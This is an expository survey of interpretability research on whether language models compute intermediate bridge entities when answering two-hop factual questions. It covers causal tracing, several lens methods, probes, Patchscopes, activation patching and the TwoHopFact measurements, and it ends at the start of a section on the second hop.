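# How language models recall intermediate entities when answering two-hop factual questions

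## Two-hop questions and how a language model recalls a single fact

A two-hop question has an answer that follows from two facts linked by an entity the question does not name. It can be a sentence to complete, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother was Lula, so the sentence ends with "Lula". A language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, can often complete such a sentence without first writing Stevie Wonder's name. Researchers want to know whether the model still identifies Stevie Wonder internally, and whether its answer depends on doing so. They call an intermediate step latent when it happens inside the network and does not appear in the text.

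The example comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*. They treat a relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another, so that singer("Superstition") = Stevie Wonder and mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. The whole question is then r2(r1(e1)) = e3, with these parts:

| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
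| e1 | head entity | "Superstition" |
| r1 | first relation | singer |
| e2 | bridge entity | Stevie Wonder |
| r2 | second relation | mother |
| e3 | answer entity | Lula |

The phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" is a descriptive mention of the bridge entity because it refers to Stevie Wonder without naming him. Replacing the phrase with his name gives the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", which has the same answer but needs only one fact.

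### How a transformer processes a prompt

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, used in much of the early work, has 48 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, common in recent work, has 32. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, and the sequence of these vectors across the layers is called the residual stream.

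Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*,

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head adds a weighted mixture of material from the current position and the positions before it, never from later ones. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix responds to patterns in the hidden state and its second adds a vector for each pattern that was present, so it can work rather like a lookup table. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state at the last position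 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. One run through all of this is a forward pass.

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) gives an idealised example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There an MLP combines the two names into a single representation of the man, and the weights attached to that representation add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another attention head brings this information to the position of "plays", where the model produces the next word.

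The architecture alone constrains how the model can process the "Superstition" prompt in two ways. First, information flows only forward through the text, so the model cannot work out the singer at the position of "singer" or "mother", only at the song title or later. Second, the layers run once each in a fixed order, so any layer that looks up Stevie Wonder's mother from a representation of Stevie Wonder must come after the layers that produced that representation.

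### The account of 2022 and 2023

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL gets "Seattle" when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. The first is an ordinary forward pass. The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject ("The Space Needle") so that the model no longer answers correctly. The third keeps the noise but restores the hidden state at one position and one layer to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information the model used to produce the answer.

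Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single hidden state at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring hidden states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also helped, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The effect at the subject's last token was the new finding, and it came mostly from MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and output its memorized properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the last position.

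The model must still select the right property of the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the relation comes after the subject, so at the token "Music" the network has no information yet about which property it will need. Geva and colleagues studied how the model extracts the right one, using GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the answer. Blocking the words that express the relation cut this probability by 35 to 45%, while blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, but at later layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the last position before information about the subject, and this held for different orders of the two in the sentence.

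Their account of recall has three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted this hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens and compared the top 50 with words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half matched. For Joe Montana the list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off early MLPs lowered the share of matches by about 88%; switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.
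2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers, steered by the relation, extract the matching attribute ("Apple") from the subject's hidden state and write it to the last position.

The third step is more than copying, because just before extraction the correct attribute ranked only around 1,000th on average in the token list at the subject position. The account also does not cover every case. In 68% of the prompts, the top token in at least one attention layer's update to the last position was the model's answer. The same was true of at least one MLP layer's update in 31% of the prompts.

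### What later work has corrected

Two studies support the view that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the entity. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, took hidden states from the last position of one prompt and inserted them into another, in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, inserting a state from a prompt about France's language into a prompt about its capital changes the output to "French" from layer 6 onward. Inserting a state from a prompt about Japan's capital into one about France's capital yields "Tokyo" only from layer 18 of 28. The gap was 10 to 16 layers across the four models. Yet the country is available much earlier at its own token, where swapping hidden states changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases even in the early layers. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall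 in Large Language Models*, offer a different kind of support. Their simple classifiers distinguished five relations with 91% accuracy using what all attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B wrote at the answer position, but with only 65% accuracy using just the part those heads brought from the first-named entity. Much of the information about the relation evidently comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

Later evidence gives less support to the idea that a fact is stored at one place in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues had supported it by changing one MLP layer to rewrite single facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that causal tracing doesn't indicate which layer to edit. The layer that tracing identifies for a fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending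 on the wording.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, explain part of this trouble. For 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer correctly. The subject's hidden state was ready early, on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. The set nearly always included several layers, and it skipped at least one layer in 33% of Llama's cases and 79% of Qwen's. In about four out of five cases, a second set was also sufficient but ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. It is unknown whether a model uses these deeper alternatives in an ordinary run, but they matter for two-hop questions because a lookup that can start only after the bridge entity has emerged needs later layers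 that can retrieve the relevant fact.

How much MLPs and attention each contribute to recall also varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models fitted the MLP account, while in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. The evidence comes from 100 facts per model, and one test did not support the finding about attention, because cutting those layers out of the restored path barely reduced the effect. A stronger test, which zeroed the layers' output, did support it.

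The most important point for two-hop questions is that a model recalls a fact along several paths at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found four mechanisms in the model Pythia-2.8b that each raise the score of the right answer. Some attention heads extract facts about the subject regardless of the relation in the prompt, so they boost "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads respond only to the relation and raise the scores of many countries at once. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs raise the scores of answers of the right type. These mechanisms are usually not enough individually, but their contributions overlap on the correct answer. Facts that change over time show a similar pattern. According to *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), a date in the prompt affects the answer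 partly by changing the hidden state at the subject and partly by acting directly on the last position, and the two effects add up.

### The compositionality gap

Language models often fail to answer a question that joins two facts even when they can recall each fact separately. Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the 2022 work tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge.

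In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. Qwen3-1.7B answered every first and second hop correctly, but only 12 of the 20 composed questions. The gap, which is the share of chains where a model answers both hops but not the composed question, was therefore 8/20, or 40%. With a different phrasing, the model answered 14 composed questions correctly and the gap fell to 30%. Llama-3.2-1B missed one first hop, so its gap is calculated over the other 19 chains, because a wrong composed answer on the excluded chain could result from the missing fact alone.

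Ignorance of the facts therefore cannot explain the gap. Model size could not explain it in the early results either, since Press and colleagues found that the gap persisted as models grew. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports an extreme case in three sizes of GPT-2. After training on single-fact questions, all three models answered 93 or 94% of those correctly, but only 1% of two-hop questions. Larger recent models have narrowed the gap without closing it. The models must fail somewhere in connecting the two facts, but right and wrong answers alone do not show where. The small models in Yavuz's test typically answered with the bridge entity itself, for instance "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that the first hop had worked and the second had not.

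*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way a model can store two facts perfectly and still be unable to chain them. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had served as a second hop in training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on. Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to the depth at which recall happens. For a single fact, the lower layers produce the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. For a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the bridge entity, and the upper layers have never learned to look up the second fact. A large model trained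 on the web may not behave like this small one.

### Three hypotheses

A model that answers a two-hop question correctly may do so compositionally, by computing a representation of Stevie Wonder from "the singer of 'Superstition'" and then applying the relation "mother" to it. If so, changing the internal representation of Stevie Wonder should change the answer, and so should editing the stored fact about his mother. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model instead recalls composite facts whole, correcting the underlying single facts will never be enough, because the corrections will not spread to the composite facts.

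On the direct route, the model associates the question with the answer and never computes the bridge entity. Training text that mentions "Superstition" and Lula close together could create such an association. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) class it as a shortcut in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. A weaker version needs no link to the song. If some heads raise the scores of many countries whenever a prompt asks for a country, that increase alone will sometimes produce the right answer to a question with few plausible answers.

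The third possibility is that both routes run in the same forward pass and their contributions add up. Yang and colleagues expect something like this, with pathways that range from shallow matching of words that occur together to real two-step inference, and the additive recall of single facts makes it plausible. It is also the hardest hypothesis to test. If a lens, a method for translating hidden states into words, decodes "Stevie" from the middle layers, the model may still have reached the answer by the direct route. And if the model still outputs "Lula" after an experimenter has overwritten that hidden state, a technique known as activation patching, the compositional route may have contributed to the original answer even though the direct route was strong enough to produce it alone.

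## What counts as evidence that an intermediate entity was computed and used

Studies of two-hop questions make four different claims about the bridge entity, and it is easy to take evidence for one of them as evidence for another. For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the claims are:

1. Decodability: a suitable tool can recover Stevie Wonder from one of the model's hidden states.
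2. Resolution: Stevie Wonder is there because the model worked out whom "the singer of 'Superstition'" refers to, and not only because his name often occurs near the song title.
3. Influence: replacing the representation of Stevie Wonder with that of another singer changes the answer to that singer's mother.
4. Reliance: in an ordinary run, the model needs the representation of Stevie Wonder to reach "Lula".

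### What would show each claim

Decodability is the easiest to establish. A tool only has to pick out Stevie Wonder more often than other singers on prompts that were not used to fit it. But a model can hold information that does not affect its output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming the language they were in. Their lens found the name of the language about equally often in four tasks: continuing the passage, noticing a sentence in another language, naming the language, and answering a question that depended on it. They then replaced the model's internal representation of the language with another, for instance "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García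 Márquez, but when continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Failing to decode the bridge entity is, by itself, only weak evidence that the model did not compute it. When Llama 3 3B correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the director in the hidden states. The model may have gone directly from the film to the year, or it may have represented the director in a form their lens could not detect. A second reading tool and an intervention gave similar results, which makes it more likely that the model went directly to the year in this case.

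To show that a model resolved a description, a researcher has to vary the description and check that the reading tracks the entity described. Even a reading at the right moment can reflect association alone. *R-lens* (2026), which presents a modified version of Gurnee and colleagues' lens, includes the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is". The modified lens finds "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2. The model can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so at "sushi" it has no access to the word "originated" and cannot have resolved the description. "Japan" is there by association, much as "football" is there for Joe Montana. If the model does resolve descriptions, Stevie Wonder should be easier to decode after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the record label of 'Superstition'", and he should also appear after "the singer of 'Sir Duke'", another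 of his songs. The entity recall score of Yang and colleagues, which the next section covers, is based on comparisons of this kind.

To show influence, an experimenter has to change the bridge entity and predict the new answer. If Elvis Presley replaces Stevie Wonder, the output should change from "Lula" to "Gladys", the name of Presley's mother. Losing "Lula" alone isn't enough, because almost any damage to the hidden states could cause that.

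If replacing the bridge entity's representation changes the answer, there is a path from that representation to the answer. The model may not ordinarily depend on this path, since a strong replacement can affect the answer more than the original representation did. There is evidence of dependence if the model can no longer answer when the representation is removed, but is little affected when something unrelated of the same size is removed. If the model still answers correctly without the representation, the result is harder to interpret, because a path that normally contributes little may have compensated.

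### Two models with the same answers

Two hypothetical models give identical answers to every two-hop question about songs and singers, and both can also recall the individual facts. One is a lookup model, which stores each composed answer as a separate entry, so "mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" retrieves "Lula" directly. The other is a chaining model, which finds the singer first and then the singer's mother. In both models, the song title activates a representation of Stevie Wonder, because text that mentions the song often goes on to mention him.

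| Test | Lookup model | Chaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the two-hop question | Lula | Lula |
| Decode the hidden state at the song title | Stevie Wonder | Stevie Wonder |
| Compare "the singer of" with "the record label of" | Stevie Wonder equally strong after both | Stevie Wonder stronger after "the singer of" |
| Replace Stevie Wonder with Elvis Presley | Lula | Gladys |
| Remove Stevie Wonder | Lula | no reliable answer |
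| Edit the single fact about Stevie Wonder's mother | Lula | the new name |
| Teach the model who sings a new song, then ask for the singer's mother | no reliable answer | the right name |

The first two tests cannot distinguish the models. The third can, but only if the lookup model does not resolve descriptions at all. It might well resolve them, since identifying "the singer of 'Superstition'" helps to predict later text, but still take its answer from the stored entry. It would then pass the third test and fail the rest of the tests in the table. Even careful evidence that a model resolves a description therefore does not show that it uses the result to answer the question.

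The lookup model also needs more storage. With 1,000 songs by 100 singers and ten facts about each singer, there are 2,000 single facts, 1,000 linking songs to singers and 1,000 about the singers. The lookup model must also store 10,000 composed answers, ten for each song. It can do this for combinations that occur often in its training text, but hardly for all of them.

In a model that uses both routes, replacing Stevie Wonder with Elvis Presley raises the score of "Gladys", but the stored entry still supports "Lula". The answer depends on which contribution is larger, so an experimenter can change it by making the replacement stronger. The bridge entity influences the answer, but the model does not strictly rely on it. Removing Stevie Wonder lowers the score of "Lula" but may still leave it highest, so experiments on real models need to report how much the scores change as well as how often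 the answer changes.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest lens is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced for GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes a hidden state h from any layer and applies the operations that the model normally applies only after the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank the tokens. The formula gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial hosted on Hugging Face, applies it to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are possible next words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer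 29.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same way as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption can fail badly on the models of the time. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also gave some words too much probability regardless of the prompt. Averaged over many texts, its output for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a bridge entity is one of these words, the lens will make it look present even when it isn't.

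Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It adds a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

They choose A and b to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's output distribution and the model's final output distribution. The resulting lens predicts the model's next token much better than the logit lens does. They also see this target as a safeguard, because training a lens to match the model's own output does not reward it for learning facts the model lacks.

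For two-hop questions, the model's final output is the wrong training target for a lens. When that output is "Lula", a tuned lens does worse on its training objective if it gives a high probability to the bridge entity, "Stevie", and better if it uses early clues to predict "Lula". Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question whose bridge entity was Mars and whose answer was "red". The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the network. "Mars" may still appear in the lens's ranking, but below predictions of the output. Taken at face value, this result would suggest that the model computed the answer early, without using Mars, as expected if it took the direct route. The safeguard does not help here, because it excludes facts the model never learned but not answers it has yet to compute.

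### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also adds a matrix to the logit lens, but Gurnee and colleagues obtain this matrix by differentiation instead of by fitting predictions. If a hidden state at one layer changes slightly, the final hidden states at that position and at later ones change too. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates the small change to its effects. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

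J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over many prompts and all positions t and t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Each layer ℓ has its own J. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, though as few as ten sequences already outperformed the other two lenses.

Averaging the Jacobian over 1,000 sequences keeps the intermediate step visible. On the prompt about a planet's colour, strengthening "Mars" makes the model more likely to output "red", so the Jacobian for that prompt alone would mix the concept of Mars with its use there. Few of the 1,000 sequences contain such a question, so the average mainly reflects the more general effect of strengthening "Mars", which is to make the model more likely to write "Mars" at some point. On the planet question, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then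 "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah".

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives a related explanation of why derivatives work better than regression. Regression predicts what the final layer usually contains when the present layer contains Mars, which includes whatever later layers tend to compute from Mars. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off that further processing. Nanda also thinks it matters that the J-lens covers later tokens, because an entity in the middle of a sentence is seldom the next word but often appears soon afterwards. Versions of the lens that cover only the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens on Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

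The J-lens approximates many nonlinear layers with one fixed matrix, which introduces error. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) traces this error mathematically to the nonlinearity and to hidden states that do not follow a Gaussian distribution. In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens's top tokens are mostly noise, although the model already represents some of the content the lens misses. At the token "Verona", for example, the modified lens in *R-lens* ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. The model may therefore represent a bridge entity earlier than the layer where the J-lens first shows it.

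The text used to compute J also matters. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) computed one J-lens from English text and another from Chinese text for the model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses had different top tokens for the same hidden state on every prompt, while two lenses computed from text in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. The disagreement was partly superficial, since at one layer the same underlying feature contributed most to both top tokens in up to 78% of prompts. The language of the text used to compute a lens can therefore change how often the lens finds the exact English name of a bridge entity, even when the model is the same.

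Even a correct list of the words read from a model's activations doesn't show how they are related. If one reading contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model may have looked up how many legs a spider has, or it may only have activated three words that often occur together.

### Names and other words of several tokens

All three lenses score single tokens, but many bridge entities have names that span two or more tokens. Researchers usually look for the first token instead. "Stevie" would then count as evidence of Stevie Wonder, though it fits Stevie Nicks equally well. With rarer names, the first token may be a fragment that begins many unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues' lens can detect Tchaikovsky only as "tch", and it showed "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot".

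Looking only for the first token of a name can also produce false negatives. After a model combines a name's tokens into a representation of a person, that representation may not resemble the one that makes the model write the first token. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the J-lens was good at finding bridge entities with single-token names but became much worse as the names grew longer. This makes it risky to compare different kinds of bridge entities, because a lens will detect countries with short names more often than people with long ones even if the model resolves both equally well.

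Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve the problem with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages, and computed the direction that best separates them from those for other words. This lens works about as well for long names as for short ones. But like the tuned lens, it is learned from text that leads up to a word and sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate entity.

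Single tokens can be ambiguous too. The unembedding matrix has one row for "bug", so a lens gives the same token whether the model represents an insect or a software fault. In two-hop questions, the bridge and the answer can be the same word. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's items asks for the headquarters of the company that makes the Toyota Alphard. The bridge is the company Toyota and the answer is the city of Toyota, so a list of tokens can't show which of them the model has represented.

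### Linear probes

A linear probe avoids the vocabulary. A researcher collects hidden states with known labels, for example some from prompts about Stevie Wonder and some from prompts about other singers, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that

p(Stevie Wonder | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the first group and low for the second. With more than two classes, the probe has one direction per class. It can detect an entity with a name of any length, but only one the researcher thought of in advance.

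A probe can learn any feature that separates the groups in its training data. If the prompts about Stevie Wonder all contain "Superstition" or "Sir Duke", the probe can reach perfect accuracy by detecting those titles, even if the model does not encode who sings them. Testing the probe on songs absent from the training set exposes this error. The bridge entity can also be confounded with the answer. If every prompt whose bridge is France asks for the capital, a probe for France may actually detect Paris, and would then seem to find the bridge even if the model produced the answer without computing the bridge.

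Gurnee and colleagues built their probes to avoid both problems. For each bridge entity, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all bridge entities. Such a probe provides better evidence that the model resolved the bridge entity, but showing that later layers use the probe's direction requires intervening on that direction.

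### Patchscopes

Instead of a formula, a Patchscope uses a language model to describe a hidden state. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run the model on the original prompt and take the hidden state h(i, ℓ) at position i and layer ℓ. They then run the same model, or another one, on a separate target prompt and carry out the replacement

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where h̄ is a hidden state in the second run and f is usually the identity. From layer ℓ* on, the second run continues as normal and the model writes its description. The target prompt can be a series of words each repeated once, so that the model repeats whatever the inserted state represents, or it can be a request for facts about a placeholder "X". Because the output is free text, it can contain a full name. The method covers lenses as a special case, in which the inserted state goes straight to the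 last layer.

The target prompt contains nothing from the original one, so information about the song can reach the second run only through the inserted hidden state. But the layers after the insertion can add knowledge, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. Suppose the state represents only the song "Superstition". The second run may retrieve the singer and output "Stevie Wonder" even though the first run had not identified him at that layer and perhaps never would, in which case the inspection itself performed the hop it was meant to detect.

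Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this problem occurs in practice. On questions such as the currency of the United States, they compared Patchscopes with the same model given the original text and the question but no hidden states. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.27 with Ministral 8B, while the text alone gave 0.64 and 0.68. Patchscopes scored lower even though Li and colleagues inserted each state at every layer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any attempt. Since a model can do well on this benchmark from the text alone, success on it cannot show that the inspected model had added any knowledge to the hidden state. When the describing model knew facts that the inspected model lacked, it filled in answers from its own knowledge.

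A better test for two-hop questions is to apply the same Patchscope to a hidden state that represents the song in a prompt that doesn't ask about its singer. If the Patchscope produces "Stevie Wonder" just as often as it does with the two-hop question, its output is no evidence that the model identified the singer to answer that question.

### Activation patching and ablation

Influence and reliance call for interventions. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and observes the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses pairs such as "The number of a's in apple is" and the same sentence with "ada" in place of "apple". For a two-hop question, the pair could be the "Superstition" prompt and one with a song by Elvis Presley. A common way to express the effect is

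recovered share = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where p is the probability of the clean prompt's answer in each run. For the single hidden state that Meng and colleagues restored in their causal tracing, the share was about 47%.

Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption method and measure can change which parts of a network appear important. It recommends swapping words in the prompt over adding noise, because noise can produce hidden states unlike any the model normally encounters, and conclusions drawn from those states may not apply to the model's normal behavior.

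The main risk in two-hop patching experiments is that the patch carries the answer as well as the bridge entity. A late hidden state from "The mother of the singer of 'Heartbreak Hotel' is" may already contain "Gladys". Copying it into a run on the same question about "Superstition" would change the output to "Gladys" even if no layer after the patch looked up anybody's mother. One remedy is to take the state from a prompt with a different second relation, such as "The birthplace of the singer of 'Heartbreak Hotel' is". The answer to that prompt is Tupelo, so if the patched run outputs "Gladys", the patch probably supplied Presley and the rest of the network supplied his mother's name. However, a representation of Presley may already include many facts about him, including his mother's name, in which case the second hop would select a fact from the representation rather than look it up.

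Swapping only the direction for one concept, as in the J-lens swaps that turn a spider into an ant, makes the patch more specific, but it may still change the answer directly because the directions for "spider" and "eight" may overlap. Nanda raises a similar concern about "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general French quality, activated by "champagne", with a separate signal that the question asks for a capital, and arrive at Paris without going through France. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the depths at which swapping the bridge entity and swapping the answer take effect. If the bridge swap worked only by inserting the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the bridge swap took effect earlier. Nanda accepts this as evidence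 against the alternative, but in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts, so the control has to be run on each model and set of questions.

Ablation removes information without putting anything in its place. An experimenter can set a component's output to zero or to its average, or remove a single direction v of length 1 from a hidden state:

h ← h − (h · v) v

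Removing a direction leaves more of the state intact, but the result depends on how well v matches the concept. *R-lens* compares directions for the same bridge entity from the logit lens, the J-lens and the modified lens, using 30 two-hop questions. On nearly all the models tested, removing the modified lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing either of the others. A small drop in accuracy can therefore mean that v captured only part of the bridge entity and the model kept using the rest. Nanda expects this to be common with J-lens directions. Experimenters can compensate by subtracting more than the measured amount, but v also contains error, and a larger subtraction does more unrelated damage.

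## Measuring recall and use of the bridge entity across many prompts

A model may identify the singer of "Superstition" and fail on most other songs, so tests on a few prompts cannot show how common latent composition is. Yang and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure it, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested each hop separately and counted the prompts that passed both tests. They wanted to detect the compositional route even where another route contributed more to the answer, so a prompt could pass even if the model answered it incorrectly.

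Yang and colleagues built their dataset, TwoHopFact, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It pairs 45,595 two-hop prompts with the one-hop prompts that name the bridge entity, and it covers 52 composition types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "birth city of novel's author". They wrote the templates by hand, chose well-known entities, and used facts as of 1 January 2022 where these change over time. The types differ greatly in size, with 3,761 prompts about the country where a video game's developer is headquartered but only 31 about the spouse of an organization's chief executive. Success also varied widely between types, so the averages below mostly reflect the types with the most prompts.

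### The first hop: does the description bring the entity to mind?

Yang and colleagues measure the first hop at the last token of the descriptive mention, where the model has just read all of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They apply the logit lens to the hidden state there and take the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. This is the entity recall score:

EntRec(ℓ) = log p(first token of e2), where p = logit lens(h(i, ℓ))

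Here, i is the position of that last token. A single score means little, so they compare it with the score for a prompt that no longer describes the bridge entity.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that at some layer the lens gives "Stevie" a probability of 0.002 after "the singer of 'Superstition'" and 0.0001 after "the singer of 'Thriller'". The scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, about −6.2 and −9.2. The score is higher for the right song, so the prompt counts as a success at that layer. Several hundred other tokens could still rank above "Stevie", and a rise from 0.0001 to 0.00011 would also have counted as one success.

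The change from "Superstition" to "Thriller" is an entity substitution. In a relation substitution, the song stays the same and the relation changes, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the description had no effect on the score, the original prompt would have the higher score about half the time, so the baseline is 0.5.

Each substitution rules out one shortcut but not another. Changing the song keeps the words "the singer of", so a success cannot come from a general boost to singers' names, but it can come from an association between the title and Stevie Wonder. Changing the relation keeps the title, which rules out that association, but "the singer of" may simply favour musicians' names more than "a plagiarist of" does. A prompt could even pass both tests because the two boosts add up. Models recall single facts partly by adding up such boosts, so this process is hard to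 distinguish clearly from identifying the singer.

With entity substitution, the success rate at the best layer was 0.71 for the 7B model, 0.72 for 13B and 0.78 for 70B. With relation substitution, it was 0.63, 0.64 and 0.76. The evidence for the first hop therefore gets stronger with size, mostly between 13B and 70B. Pan and colleagues write in their survey that LLaMA-2 models recall the bridge entity "reliably", which overstates these results. If a model resolved some descriptions and performed at chance on the rest, a rate of 0.71 would mean it resolved 42% of them, because 0.42 + 0.58/2 = 0.71.

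Counting layers from 0, the entity substitution peaks fall at layers 31, 39 and 79, the last layers of the three models. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so the score is the probability that the text continues with "Stevie". A high score there shows that the model can predict the name after the description, but the second hop cannot use this information because no later layer can pass it on to the end of the prompt. The relation substitution peak in the 7B model is at layer 20, which leaves more layers to pass the information on. In the larger models, those peaks are again near the last layer, at layers 36 and 75.

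To check that the score measures recall, Yang and colleagues added a comma after the description, where a name could follow ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder"). They then slightly changed the hidden state at the description to raise the score. In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, this made the name more likely after the comma in more than half of cases. This shows that the direction they measured promotes the name, but it is weaker evidence that the model had already identified the person.

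### The second hop: does more recall change the answer?

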